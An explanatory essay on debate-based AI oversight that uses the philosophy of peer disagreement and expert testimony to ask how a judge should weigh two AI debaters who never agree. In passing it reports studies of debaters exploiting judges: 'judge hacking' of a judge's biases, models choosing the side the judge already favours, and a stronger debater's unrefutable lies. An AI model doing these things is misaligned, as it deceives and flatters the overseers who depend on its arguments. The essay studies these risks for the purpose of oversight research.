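# How to judge AI debaters who keep disagreeing

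## What is debate-based oversight, and why do the debaters keep disagreeing?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for incompatible answers before a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Debate-based oversight responds to a weakness in how developers train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research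 project in the quantitative social sciences, where even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of keeping supervision accurate when AI systems are more capable than their supervisors.

The board game Go gave Irving and colleagues an idea for how to judge answers to questions in ordinary language. A novice who asks a champion-level program for the best move can't tell whether its answer is right. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for a countermove, ask the first copy to respond, and continue until the game ends, when anyone who knows the rules can count the score.

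### The game of 2018

Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The judge's instruction can be as simple as choosing the agent who "said the most useful true thing". Each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

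Their running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge doesn't end the debate as soon as they feel sure, because stopping after Alice's passport objection would have sent the traveller to the wrong place.

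The purpose of these debates is to train the agents. Each agent debates copies of itself many times and is rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. Once trained, it can answer questions without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still describes debate as a way for a weaker judge to assign rewards to a stronger model's answers. The hope is that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

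Later experimenters often use a finer reward than win or lose. In the study by Michael and colleagues, where people played the debaters, the judge stated a credence in each answer after each round, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, whether or not the answer was true. If the final credences were 0.7 for answer A and 0.3 for answer B, A's defender would score about −0.51 and B's about −1.74. The two scores do not add up to a constant, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, but a debater can gain only if the judge loses confidence in the other's answer.

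### Who picks the sides

In an assigned debate, the experimenter gives each debater an answer to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a science-fiction story and argued over a question about it before a judge who could not see the story. Their prompts assigned one model the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

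In an open debate, one debater chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call this debater the protagonist in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). If the protagonist chooses the first of two solutions to an arithmetic problem, its opponent, the antagonist, has to defend the second. In the 2018 game, both agents could pick any answer, including the same one. Kenton and colleagues left to future work a version in which both debaters choose freely.

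In consultancy, there is no opponent. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. If the adviser insists that the captain in the story lied to his crew, the judge has to find any flaw in the argument without help. Michael and colleagues, who devised this baseline, gave the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so that the judge could infer nothing from which answer it defended. Comparing debate with consultancy shows how much the opponent contributes.

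A judge does not have to pick a side. To suspend judgment is to consider a question and neither believe nor disbelieve the answer, as most people do when asked whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on this line of research, describes a judge who thinks debater A argued much better but still reports 50-50 because A has not made a complete case.

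### Three causes of persistent disagreement

In nearly all of these experiments, both debaters are still defending incompatible answers when the debate ends. A debater may keep disagreeing because someone assigned it a side, because it gains only by winning, or because it believes its answer. The cause matters to the judge, who can learn something about the evidence from experts who read it differently, but not from experts who were told to disagree.

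Assigning the debaters different answers is enough to keep them disagreeing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines debate as a protocol in which *a*ᵢᵗ = *a*ᵢ⁰ for every *t*, where *a*ᵢᵗ is the answer that debater *i* defends at turn *t*. Whatever the question, such a debate runs to the last turn and ends with the debaters still defending two different answers.

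The open debates run by Kenton and colleagues show that the debaters' persistent disagreement has little to do with differences of opinion. The researchers reused assigned debates they had already run, and labelled as protagonist the debater defending the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. In the main experiments, both debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The antagonist was therefore a copy of a model that preferred the other answer, but it still argued its side to the end. The model's own choice was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so the antagonist defended the correct answer on the rest.

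An audience member asked Bowman why a system should have to defend something it may not believe, and suggested peer review as a better model, since there the party making a claim believes it. Bowman answered that nobody should assume a language model asked to pick the correct side will pick the one its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where courts use adversaries because everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. But he expected debaters to get more freedom over what they defend once debates move beyond two-choice questions.

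Rewarding debaters for winning makes them just as stubborn even when no side is assigned, because a debater that concedes loses the reward. Michael and colleagues penalized judges slightly for each extra round but did not penalize debaters, so that a debater who expected to lose would have no reason to lose sooner. The aim of winning can also influence which side a debater picks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected four models' views on 300 moral and otherwise contested questions and kept the 145 on which every model's view stayed the same after rewording. When a model was told about a judge likely to hold the opposite view and then allowed to choose a side, it tended to choose the judge's side over its own. The models did this when prompted, without having been trained on debate verdicts. *Humans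 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for what might follow with training, when advanced systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases.

Belief is the hardest of the three causes to establish. Carro and colleagues counted a model as believing something if it took the same stance across repeated runs and paraphrases, which is a modest standard. By that standard, the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. However, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones they made against their beliefs as better.

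A judge should not take a debater's confidence as a sign that it believes its side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models with assigned sides, and privately asked each debater for its chance of winning after every speech. The average rose from 73% to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%, although their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. When a model debated a copy of itself, the average still rose, from 64% to 75%. These figures are estimates of winning, not of whether the motion is true. Still, when two copies of one model take opposite sides and both grow more confident, they seem to be responding to their assigned roles.

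More evidence comes from a different practice, also called debate, in which several models discuss a problem to reach a common answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) put ten copies of a small model in a team, gave them no sides and no prize for winning, and let them read one another's reasoning over three rounds. The copies adopted the majority's answer at rates of up to 85.5%, often abandoning correct answers to do so. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) likewise traces failures in such discussions to agents that echo each other without substantive justification. So without assigned sides or a contest, the usual problem is that models give way too easily. The models in the ten-copy teams had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may give way less easily. Still, persistent disagreement in oversight experiments most likely comes from the set-up, with the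 debaters' beliefs playing a small and mostly unmeasured part.

### Why a debater who switches loses

The 2018 proposal gives debaters a motive to hold firm and also counts a change of answer as a loss. Suppose Alice answers "Alaska", Bob counters with "Bali", and Alice responds, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues say Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska, the answer Alice had committed to defending.

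Their reason concerns length. The points and counterpoints that bear on the vacation question form a tree much too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. A debater who could switch answers whenever the old one failed would bring the whole tree back into the debate. In the paper's small experiment, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else of the image, and one of them was lying about which digit the image showed. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program's win rate in the six-pixel game rose from 74.4% to 88.9%.

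Irving and colleagues grant that the rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk. But they are considering debaters at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They assume that both debaters are then already using the best arguments available, so neither can learn anything from the other. A debater that changed its mind partway through would only show that its opening answer had been a mistake, so at equilibrium neither debater does.

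*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay calling for psychologists and others to study how people judge debates, observes in a note that if telling the truth wins, ties will be common between strong players, since a debater who disagrees with a true statement loses. So under the original rules, ideal debaters could often agree from their opening answers onward. Experimenters rarely let that happen, because two debaters with the same answer give the judge nothing to choose between. Even in the digit experiment, Irving and colleagues decided beforehand which player would lie.

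### Disagreement and stalling

If debaters normally finish as far apart as they started, failure to agree can't be the sign that a debate has gone wrong. The judge can look instead at whether the dispute has narrowed to something they can check, as it does in another game from the 2018 paper, this time between people. Both debaters see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel of it. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to maintain that it is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible story left, and Alice reveals it. Bob never concedes, but he doesn't have to, because the judge can now see the pixel they disagree about.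 OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the same general aim, which is for the debaters to move to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

A stall is a debate that ends without reaching any disputed point the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues give a minimal example, a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody ever reveals the coin. Other debates stall because the turns run out. In another of their examples, the debaters argue about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem, and the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. Given enough turns, the debaters may narrow the dispute to one inference that the judge can check. The judge can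 then rule even though the debaters still disagree. If the turns run out first, the judge can't tell which of them is right about the lemma.

Jiang and colleagues call the disputed premise or step at the root of a disagreement a crux. A debate succeeds if it arrives at a crux that the judge can evaluate, even if the debaters still disagree. Agreement doesn't guarantee success either. One possible ending they list for discussions in which participants may switch positions is that both settle on the wrong answer.

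When two equally good doctors study the same scan and reach opposite diagnoses, the patient has a reason to doubt both, and a stronger one if the doctors talk it over for an hour and neither changes their mind. Debate deliberately creates the same situation, with two equally able experts who have the same evidence and never agree, yet its designers expect the judge to leave better informed.

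## Does the equal-weight view tell a judge to split the difference between two debaters?

For about twenty years, philosophers have argued over what two such doctors should do when neither can persuade the other. They call the doctors epistemic peers, meaning that each is as well informed as the other and as likely to be right on the question. Some philosophers hold that peers who disagree should adopt a view halfway between theirs. If the same advice applied to anyone who listens to peers disagree, a debate between two equally able AI systems would leave every judge at 50-50, whatever the debaters said. Whether it applies depends on why the peers should compromise.

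### The case for meeting in the middle

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20% tip. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before and usually agree, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is especially tired, has drunk more than usual, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen argues that both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), the compromise is between degrees of belief, not sums of money, so nobody should conclude that the share is $44.

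The equal-weight view generalizes the example into a rule that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. Kelly (2010), who rejects the rule in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates it with an agnostic whose credence that God exists is 0.5 and an atheist whose credence is 0.1. Under the rule, both should move to 0.3. Richard Feldman, an early defender of the view, used a coarser scheme in which a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgment. He argued that when two equally sensible and careful people have reviewed the same information and reached opposite conclusions, neither view is privileged and both people should suspend judgment.

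In one of Feldman's examples, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window at a college quad. One sees the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, so strictly speaking their evidence differs. Feldman thinks both should still lose a good deal of confidence, because each has private evidence and neither has a reason to think their own is better. This weakens Peter van Inwagen's defence of standing firm, which is that a person may have an insight they can't communicate, because their opponent may have one too.

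Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the equal-weight view by asking what would follow if it were false. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right, the disagreement alone would give her some evidence that she was the better judge. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, retells the argument with two copy-editors who compare their error counts over a long series of articles. An editor who was 70% confident that she was right in every disagreement would end up extremely confident that she had the better record, without ever checking a count against the truth.

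Elga's exact rule, which Alastair Wilson quotes in a critique, is that your confidence in your own answer after a disagreement should equal the "prior conditional probability that you would be right". "Prior" means before you think the question through or hear the other person's opinion. "Conditional" means given what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. So the friend who got $43 should ask how often he would be right on evenings like this one when the two of them get different answers. Judging by their record, he would be right about half the time, so his confidence should be about a half.

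The independence principle stops him from dismissing her answer by reasoning that the share is $43, that she got $45, and that she must therefore have made the mistake. In Christensen's version, a person should assess explanations of a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. They should move towards the peer's belief to the extent that their own error would explain the disagreement as well as the peer's error would. The friend may discount her answer because she has had too much wine, but not because it differs from his. Christensen compares the pair to two people whose watches, of the same make and age, show 4:10 and 4:20. Neither person should trust a watch more just because they are wearing it.

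### Reasons to stand firm

On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep a belief even though a peer disagrees. Kelly once defended a strong form of this view, in which whoever has judged the shared evidence correctly may keep their belief. By 2010 he had moved to what he calls the total-evidence view, which lies between the steadfast and equal-weight views.

Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one ends with a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis and the other with 0.2. Suppose also that the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, so 0.2 is the reasonable response. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds it strange that the evidence should determine what is reasonable before the two meet but count for nothing afterwards. In another of his cases, the evidence warrants a credence of 0.3, but both peers misread it and start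 at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet, go over the same weak evidence, and settle on 0.8. Under the equal-weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both, though neither had a good reason for anything near it.

Kelly thinks peers' opinions do count as evidence. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each independently judges it unsound. She should become less confident, because even people who reason perfectly can't be certain that they have. So two kinds of evidence count. The proof is first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question. The colleagues' verdicts are higher-order evidence, which concerns how well somebody has judged the first-order evidence. One colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel out a valid proof, but rejection by a whole profession might come close to doing so.

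Defenders of the equal-weight view answer that misleading evidence is still evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a logician who overlooks a subtle error in a proof and shows it to a capable colleague, who approves it. The logician may then reasonably believe the proof is correct. This makes Kelly's case of the two overconfident peers look less absurd, but it doesn't explain why the first-order evidence should stop counting when peers disagree.

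Jennifer Lackey thinks the right response to disagreement depends on how well justified the belief was beforehand. She imagines that she is working out how many of her colleagues will attend a conference, and one of them denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Lackey sees no reason to become less sure that 2 + 2 = 4. She can tell that she is sincere and alert, but she can't be as sure that he is, so the best explanation is that something has gone wrong with him.

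However, strong justification isn't always enough to let you stay confident when someone disagrees, as Christensen's lottery example shows. A friend holds one of a million tickets, and its number is the sum of three six-digit figures printed on it. You add them in your head, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and remain at least 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. Then your friend adds them and says she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a lot, because she is as good at addition as you are.

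The kind of reasoning behind a belief matters more than how sure someone feels. If the friend in the restaurant had said that each share was $450, more than the entire bill, the others could have dismissed her answer. Christensen explains that comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not made that comparison.

David Enoch objects that nobody can treat their own beliefs as one more reading on an instrument, since everyone has to reason from what they already believe. A person who believes that a text contains 76 errors may therefore count a colleague's figure of 70 as the colleague's mistake. Enoch still thinks this person should lose some confidence in their figure and in both editors' reliability, but more in the colleague's reliability than in their own. Justin accuses him of counting the disagreement twice, once as the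 colleague's mistake and again as a sign of one's own. But a single piece of evidence can lower several probabilities at once, and by different amounts, which weakens Justin's objection. Elga's argument about the long series of disagreements is a better answer to Enoch, who considers its conclusion unwelcome but worth accepting to avoid scepticism.

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion. Christensen tests this idea with two doctors choosing between two theories of a patient's illness. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor is 65% confident in A, and the other is 35% confident in it. If both ways of weighing simplicity against fit are reasonable, the disagreement isn't a sign that either doctor has made a mistake. But if theory A calls for an excruciating treatment, Christensen thinks it would be wrong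 for the first doctor to prescribe it while granting that his colleague's 35% is as well supported as his own 65%.

He used to think that the case for compromise depended on rejecting permissivism, but in an interview with 3:16 AM he says he now regards the two as pretty much separate issues. Justin offers one way to separate them, which is to define peers as people equally likely to be accurate. Two editors who disagree about the number of errors in a text may both be reasonable, but at most one of them can be right.

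Another kind of objection is that the equal-weight view undermines itself, because philosophers disagree about it and so, by its own standard, its defenders should lose confidence in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes any view which recommends giving ground on every subject. He instead adopts a partly conciliatory view, under which people should give ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. J. Dixon argued in 2024 that no defence can succeed, because peers will also dispute its premises, and its author should then give those up too.

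Justin answers that averaging many people's degrees of belief, or credences, doesn't automatically lead to suspending judgment. If eight out of ten philosophers have a credence of 0.8 in the equal-weight view and the other two have 0.1, the average is 0.66, which might still be enough to count as believing it. So the view isn't necessarily defeated, but whether it is depends on how many philosophers accept it, and Justin describes its reception as largely negative.

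### The judge's position

Nearly all of this concerns people who have already reached an answer. The judge in a debate has no earlier answer to defend, so several of the reasons for standing firm don't apply. Enoch's point about reasoning from one's own beliefs gives the judge no reason to favour Alice over Bob. Neither does Lackey's point about knowing oneself best, because the judge sees both debaters from outside. The self-defeat objection also matters less, because a judge who asks how often each debater is right needs only the rules of probability, not a principle about how people should treat each other's opinions.

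Kelly agrees with the equal-weight view about a third party who can't see the evidence. If this person knows only that one of two equally well-informed people has a credence of 0.2 and the other 0.8, Kelly says, 0.5 is at least as reasonable as any other credence. He disagrees with the view's defenders only about people who also have the evidence.

The judge also isn't the debaters' peer, because people build debates for judges who know less than the debaters or reason less well. Elga describes complete deference to a better-informed adviser. If a forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, a person who treats her as an expert makes it 60% too. A judge can't defer completely to both debaters when they insist on opposite answers. The judge's position is closer to that of the layperson in Alvin Goldman's work, who has to choose between two experts, than to that of the diner with the bill.

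A larger difference between the philosophers' cases and an assigned debate is that an assigned debater's claim doesn't report a belief. Kelly observes that another person's belief is evidence for the same reason that litmus paper is. The paper turns red in acid, and a good forecaster tends to expect rain when rain is coming. An assigned debater's claim is more like litmus paper that somebody has dyed red in advance, because the debater would have made the same claim whichever answer was true.

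This also removes the usual reason for compromise, which is that at least one of the two diners has made a mistake and neither can tell who. Two debaters who were assigned their sides can disagree without either making a mistake, because the one defending the false answer may know it is false. Their dispute is therefore not a disagreement between peers in the philosophers' sense, even if they are equally able.

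Experimenters often use two copies of the same model as debaters, which makes them about as equal in ability as two reasoners can be. But the copies also share their training and blind spots, so their judgments are less independent than those of Elga's friends, who judge the race independently of each other. Kelly stresses that agreement among peers is weaker evidence the less independently they reached it.

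### What a bare disagreement is worth

How much a judge can learn from a disagreement depends on how likely the disagreement was under each answer. Justin takes an example from Brandon Carey in which two copy-editors agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree the other 10%, with each of them right in half of those disagreements. Before they compare notes, each editor has an 85% chance of being right. (Justin says 80%, which leaves out the disagreements in which that editor is right.) Once they learn that they disagree, each should lower their credence to 50%, because each is right in half of the cases where they disagree.

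The same method works for a judge. Suppose the judge starts with a credence of 0.5 that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Debater A says yes and debater B says no. Let *s*₁ be the chance of this split if the answer is yes, and *s*₂ the chance of it if the answer is no. By Bayes' theorem, the judge's new credence in yes is *s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂). The table applies this formula to four arrangements. In the two with free advisers, each adviser answers independently and is equally reliable whichever answer is true.

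| How A came to say yes and B no | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Credence in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter assigned the sides | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both answered freely, and each is right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 50% |
| Both answered freely, and A is right 90% of the time and B 70% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.27/0.34, about 79% |
| A chose its side and is right 80% of the time, and B had to take the other | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

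When debaters are assigned opposing sides, they are certain to disagree, so the judge learns nothing from their disagreement. The judge's credence is 50% afterwards only because it was 50% before. A judge who started at 80%, perhaps because they already knew something about the subject, should stay at 80%. Moving toward 50% would treat the experimenter's instructions as evidence against the more likely answer.

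Two equally reliable advisers who answer freely and disagree also leave the judge's view unchanged, but for a different reason. Each answer is real evidence, and the two cancel out. This case most resembles the restaurant bill.

When one adviser is more reliable, the split favours that adviser, though by less than their record alone would suggest. A's 90% falls to 79% because B, who is also right more often than not, disagrees. Averaging instead gives a credence of 0.6 in yes, midway between the 0.9 that A's answer alone would justify and the 0.3 that B's alone would justify. So splitting the difference is a poor summary even of Elga's own rule when the advisers are unequal, because his rule uses the probability that each would be right if they disagreed. Averaging can also produce inconsistent credences, as Justin reports from work by Jehle and Fitelson. If two people average their credences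 in only some of a set of exclusive possibilities, the total may no longer come to 1.

The 79% figure holds only if the advisers' errors are independent. If *c* is the chance that both are right, then A alone is right with probability 0.9 − *c* and B alone with probability 0.7 − *c*. With independent errors, *c* is 0.63. If B were right only when A was, *c* would be 0.7 and A would be right in every disagreement. At the other extreme, if the two were never wrong together, *c* would be 0.6 and A would be right in 75% of disagreements.

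Two copies of one model have the same overall reliability, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be the right one, however closely their errors match. Shared blind spots matter much more when the copies agree. Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time are right in almost 99% of the cases where they give the same answer. Two copies that always gave the same answer would be right in only 90%.

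Open debate, in which one debater chooses its side and the other must oppose it, is the one common arrangement where a judge can learn something from who is arguing which side. A judge who knew which debater had chosen, and how often such choices are right, could use that rate as the starting probability that the chosen side is correct, before reading any argument. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the rate was well above 50%. The opponent's disagreement would not lower this probability, because the rules require the opponent to disagree whichever side is chosen.

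The judge would still need a record from questions of the same kind, which is hard to compile for questions people can't answer. A debater's choice may also echo the judge's own view, as tended to happen in the study by Carro and colleagues. A judge who treated such a choice as evidence would be counting their own opinion twice.

This all assumes that one of the two answers is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students whose mathematics answers sometimes differ. When they do, each student is right 40% of the time, and both are wrong the other 20%. Given that record, equal treatment means a credence of 0.4 in each answer. A judge could be in the same position when debaters defend two of many possible answers, and making the judge choose between them would hide the possibility that both are wrong.

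### A judge who can read the arguments

So disagreement between two evenly matched debaters gives the judge no reason to favour either. But the transcript usually also contains quotations, calculations and objections, which are first-order evidence or at least point to some. Kelly's onlooker was stuck at 0.5 because they had no such evidence.

The independence principle doesn't stop a judge from using an error found in a debater's argument. The principle applies to a disputant who wants to dismiss a peer by appealing to the reasoning the peer disputes. A judge who follows Alice's sum line by line and sees that she forgot the tip isn't doing that, because the judge had no view about the bill and found the error by examining Alice's argument. If the equal-weight view forbade this kind of checking, it would also forbid anyone to form an opinion from evidence, and there would be no opinions to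 weigh.

On a stricter reading of the equal-weight view, a judge who decides that Alice is wrong might still have to defer to her, or at least move most of the way toward her answer, because she is better at this than the judge. That might be right if Alice were the only adviser, but Bob is just as able and he contradicts her. If both answered freely, their opinions cancel out, and if someone assigned their sides, their claims carry no weight. In either case, the judge is left with their own reading.

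Suppose in debates like this one, the side the judge finds stronger is right 60% of the time. The judge's credence in that side should then be 60%, even though both debaters are far more capable than the judge.

A judge may also be able to settle a dispute without matching the debaters' skill. Someone who can't calculate a 20% tip can still reject a $450 share of a restaurant bill by seeing that the whole bill is less than that. The designers of debate hope that an honest debater can steer the argument towards a point the judge can verify this easily.

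The case for staying at 50-50 is strongest when the judge has no such check and can't assess the arguments. Christensen imagines two people who can usually tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. One says a certain number is prime, and the other says it isn't. They have equally good records, and neither can offer any reasoning. A bystander without a calculator has only their two opinions to go on and should give them equal weight. A judge who can't follow the steps of a long technical argument may be in much the same position, because the argument adds little to the debater's assertion of its conclusion.

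Such a judge may still find one side more convincing, and the case is stronger here. Justin describes a pilot who calculates that her small plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot warns that at this altitude they may be suffering from hypoxia, which impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Justin argues that she should revise her belief and can't dismiss the warning by pointing out how certain she is about the fuel.

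A judge who knows that judges like them pick the right side of such debates only half the time should likewise leave their credence where it was, however convincing Bob seems. Whether the judge should then withhold a verdict is a separate question.

This reason for staying put comes from the judge's unreliability, though, not from the equality of the debaters, so it would hold even if one debater were much more able than the other. If some kinds of false answers are easier to make attractive than true ones, the side that a judge finds stronger might be right only 40% of the time, and a judge who knew this should lean towards the other side. To find that percentage, somebody has to score judges on debates about questions with known answers, and then assume that the result carries over to questions that no judge could answer alone.

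## How can a judge learn from two experts who never agree?

A judge who can't follow a technical argument may still be able to tell which expert to trust. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* whether a layperson can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another who contradicts them. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thinks it doesn't have to be, though he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

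Goldman's layperson has no opinions on the subject, or none firm enough to use. Scientists often judge a colleague by whether she agrees with them on questions they have studied themselves, but a layperson can't do that. He considers five other kinds of evidence.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A judge can first look at the experts' own arguments. Some of their statements are exoteric, meaning a layperson can check them, and others are esoteric, meaning only experts can. If an engineer says a bridge is unsafe because its alloy cracks below −20°C and last night was colder than that, anyone can look up the temperature, but few people can check the claim about the alloy. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric. A layperson also can't easily tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and the other expert will usually dispute that too.

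Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an argument. In direct justification, the layperson gains good reasons to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, the layperson infers which expert knows more from the way they argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while her own evidence goes unanswered. The layperson can't tell whether her rebuttals are sound, but the pattern suggests that she knows more about the question and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing much.

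The layperson can also ask whether other experts agree, and look at credentials, which Goldman treats as a kind of agreement by the people who awarded them. The layperson can also consider each expert's interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

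Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check it even in a field they don't understand, because a statement that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can assess later. In 2000, for example, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, especially when there are too many possible answers for lucky guesses. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others, including the people they train.

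### Two copies with opposite rewards

Now suppose Alice and Bob are two copies of one AI model, assigned opposite answers, and training rewards each only when the judge picks its side. They have the same track record and credentials. Their interests are equally strong and opposed, so the judge has no reason to discount one debater more than the other.

Knowing their interests can still help the judge weigh particular statements. If Bob admits a point that hurts his case, he probably expected to lose the argument over it, which is some evidence that the point is true. The judge learns much less when Alice praises her own evidence.

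The judge could also ask a third copy, with no side to defend, what it thinks. Its answer would be evidence about the question, but further copies would add less and less. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show when a second opinion counts for something. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the event that the first expert believes it, and *Y* the event that the second does. The second expert's agreement supports *H* only if

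P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*).

The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who believes whatever his guru believes fails this test. So does one who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, if he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, whichever answer is true. If a judge who starts at 50% hears one copy say yes, the judge's credence in yes should rise to 80%. If a second copy would agree 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, its agreement raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, a credence of about 86%. So asking more copies can average out random slips, but not the mistakes they all make. The judge could also collect these opinions without a debate.

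Only the arguments remain. A judge who can follow them learns from them directly, as Goldman's layperson would. But arguing well is a sign of something different when the debaters are copies. Goldman's layperson reasons that the expert who argued better probably knows more, and that the one who knows more is probably right. Alice and Bob know exactly the same things, so if Alice answers every objection and Bob leaves several unanswered, a likelier explanation is that she had the easier side to defend.

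Alice's side may have been easier to defend because it was true, or because it fitted what the judge already believed. Bob may also just have replied poorly this time. The quality of the arguments is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Equally skilled debaters still help, because with unequal ones the judge couldn't easily tell a strong case from a strong debater. Irving and colleagues also want the debaters closely matched, because a much stronger Alice might be able to tell lies that Bob couldn't refute.

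Even when both debaters are the same model, speaking first or second may give one of them an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, though this doubles what the judge has to read. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it produces a reply. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover but not necessarily to refute, because a debater could detect its opponent's lie with certainty and still have no way to convince the judge.

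Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, so the judge also loses some of the signs that give away an unreliable human expert. He argues that people should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage over them, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in some cases, such as when a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees. In an assigned debate between two copies, the experimenter always arranges for a comparably reliable system to disagree. A judge who followed Lange's rule literally would therefore never defer to either debater and would have to rely on the arguments.

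### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople can't solve Goldman's problem in the cases where they most need to. He agrees that people use all five kinds of evidence and that these help distinguish good experts from bad ones. But he thinks applying them takes expertise when the experts are in a serious dispute.

He argues that in a lasting dispute, both sides usually have members with excellent credentials. Both can also point to the other's interests, as when climate sceptics say that climate scientists depend on grants. Agreement among scientists counts for less if they are only following each other, but a layperson can't tell how much scientists in a given field ought to rely on their colleagues. Track records are also hard for a layperson to judge. A driver can see that the new brake pads work, but not whether the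 old ones needed replacing. And experts still argue about how many deaths past recessions caused or prevented, so a layperson can hardly use those recessions to judge economists' predictions.

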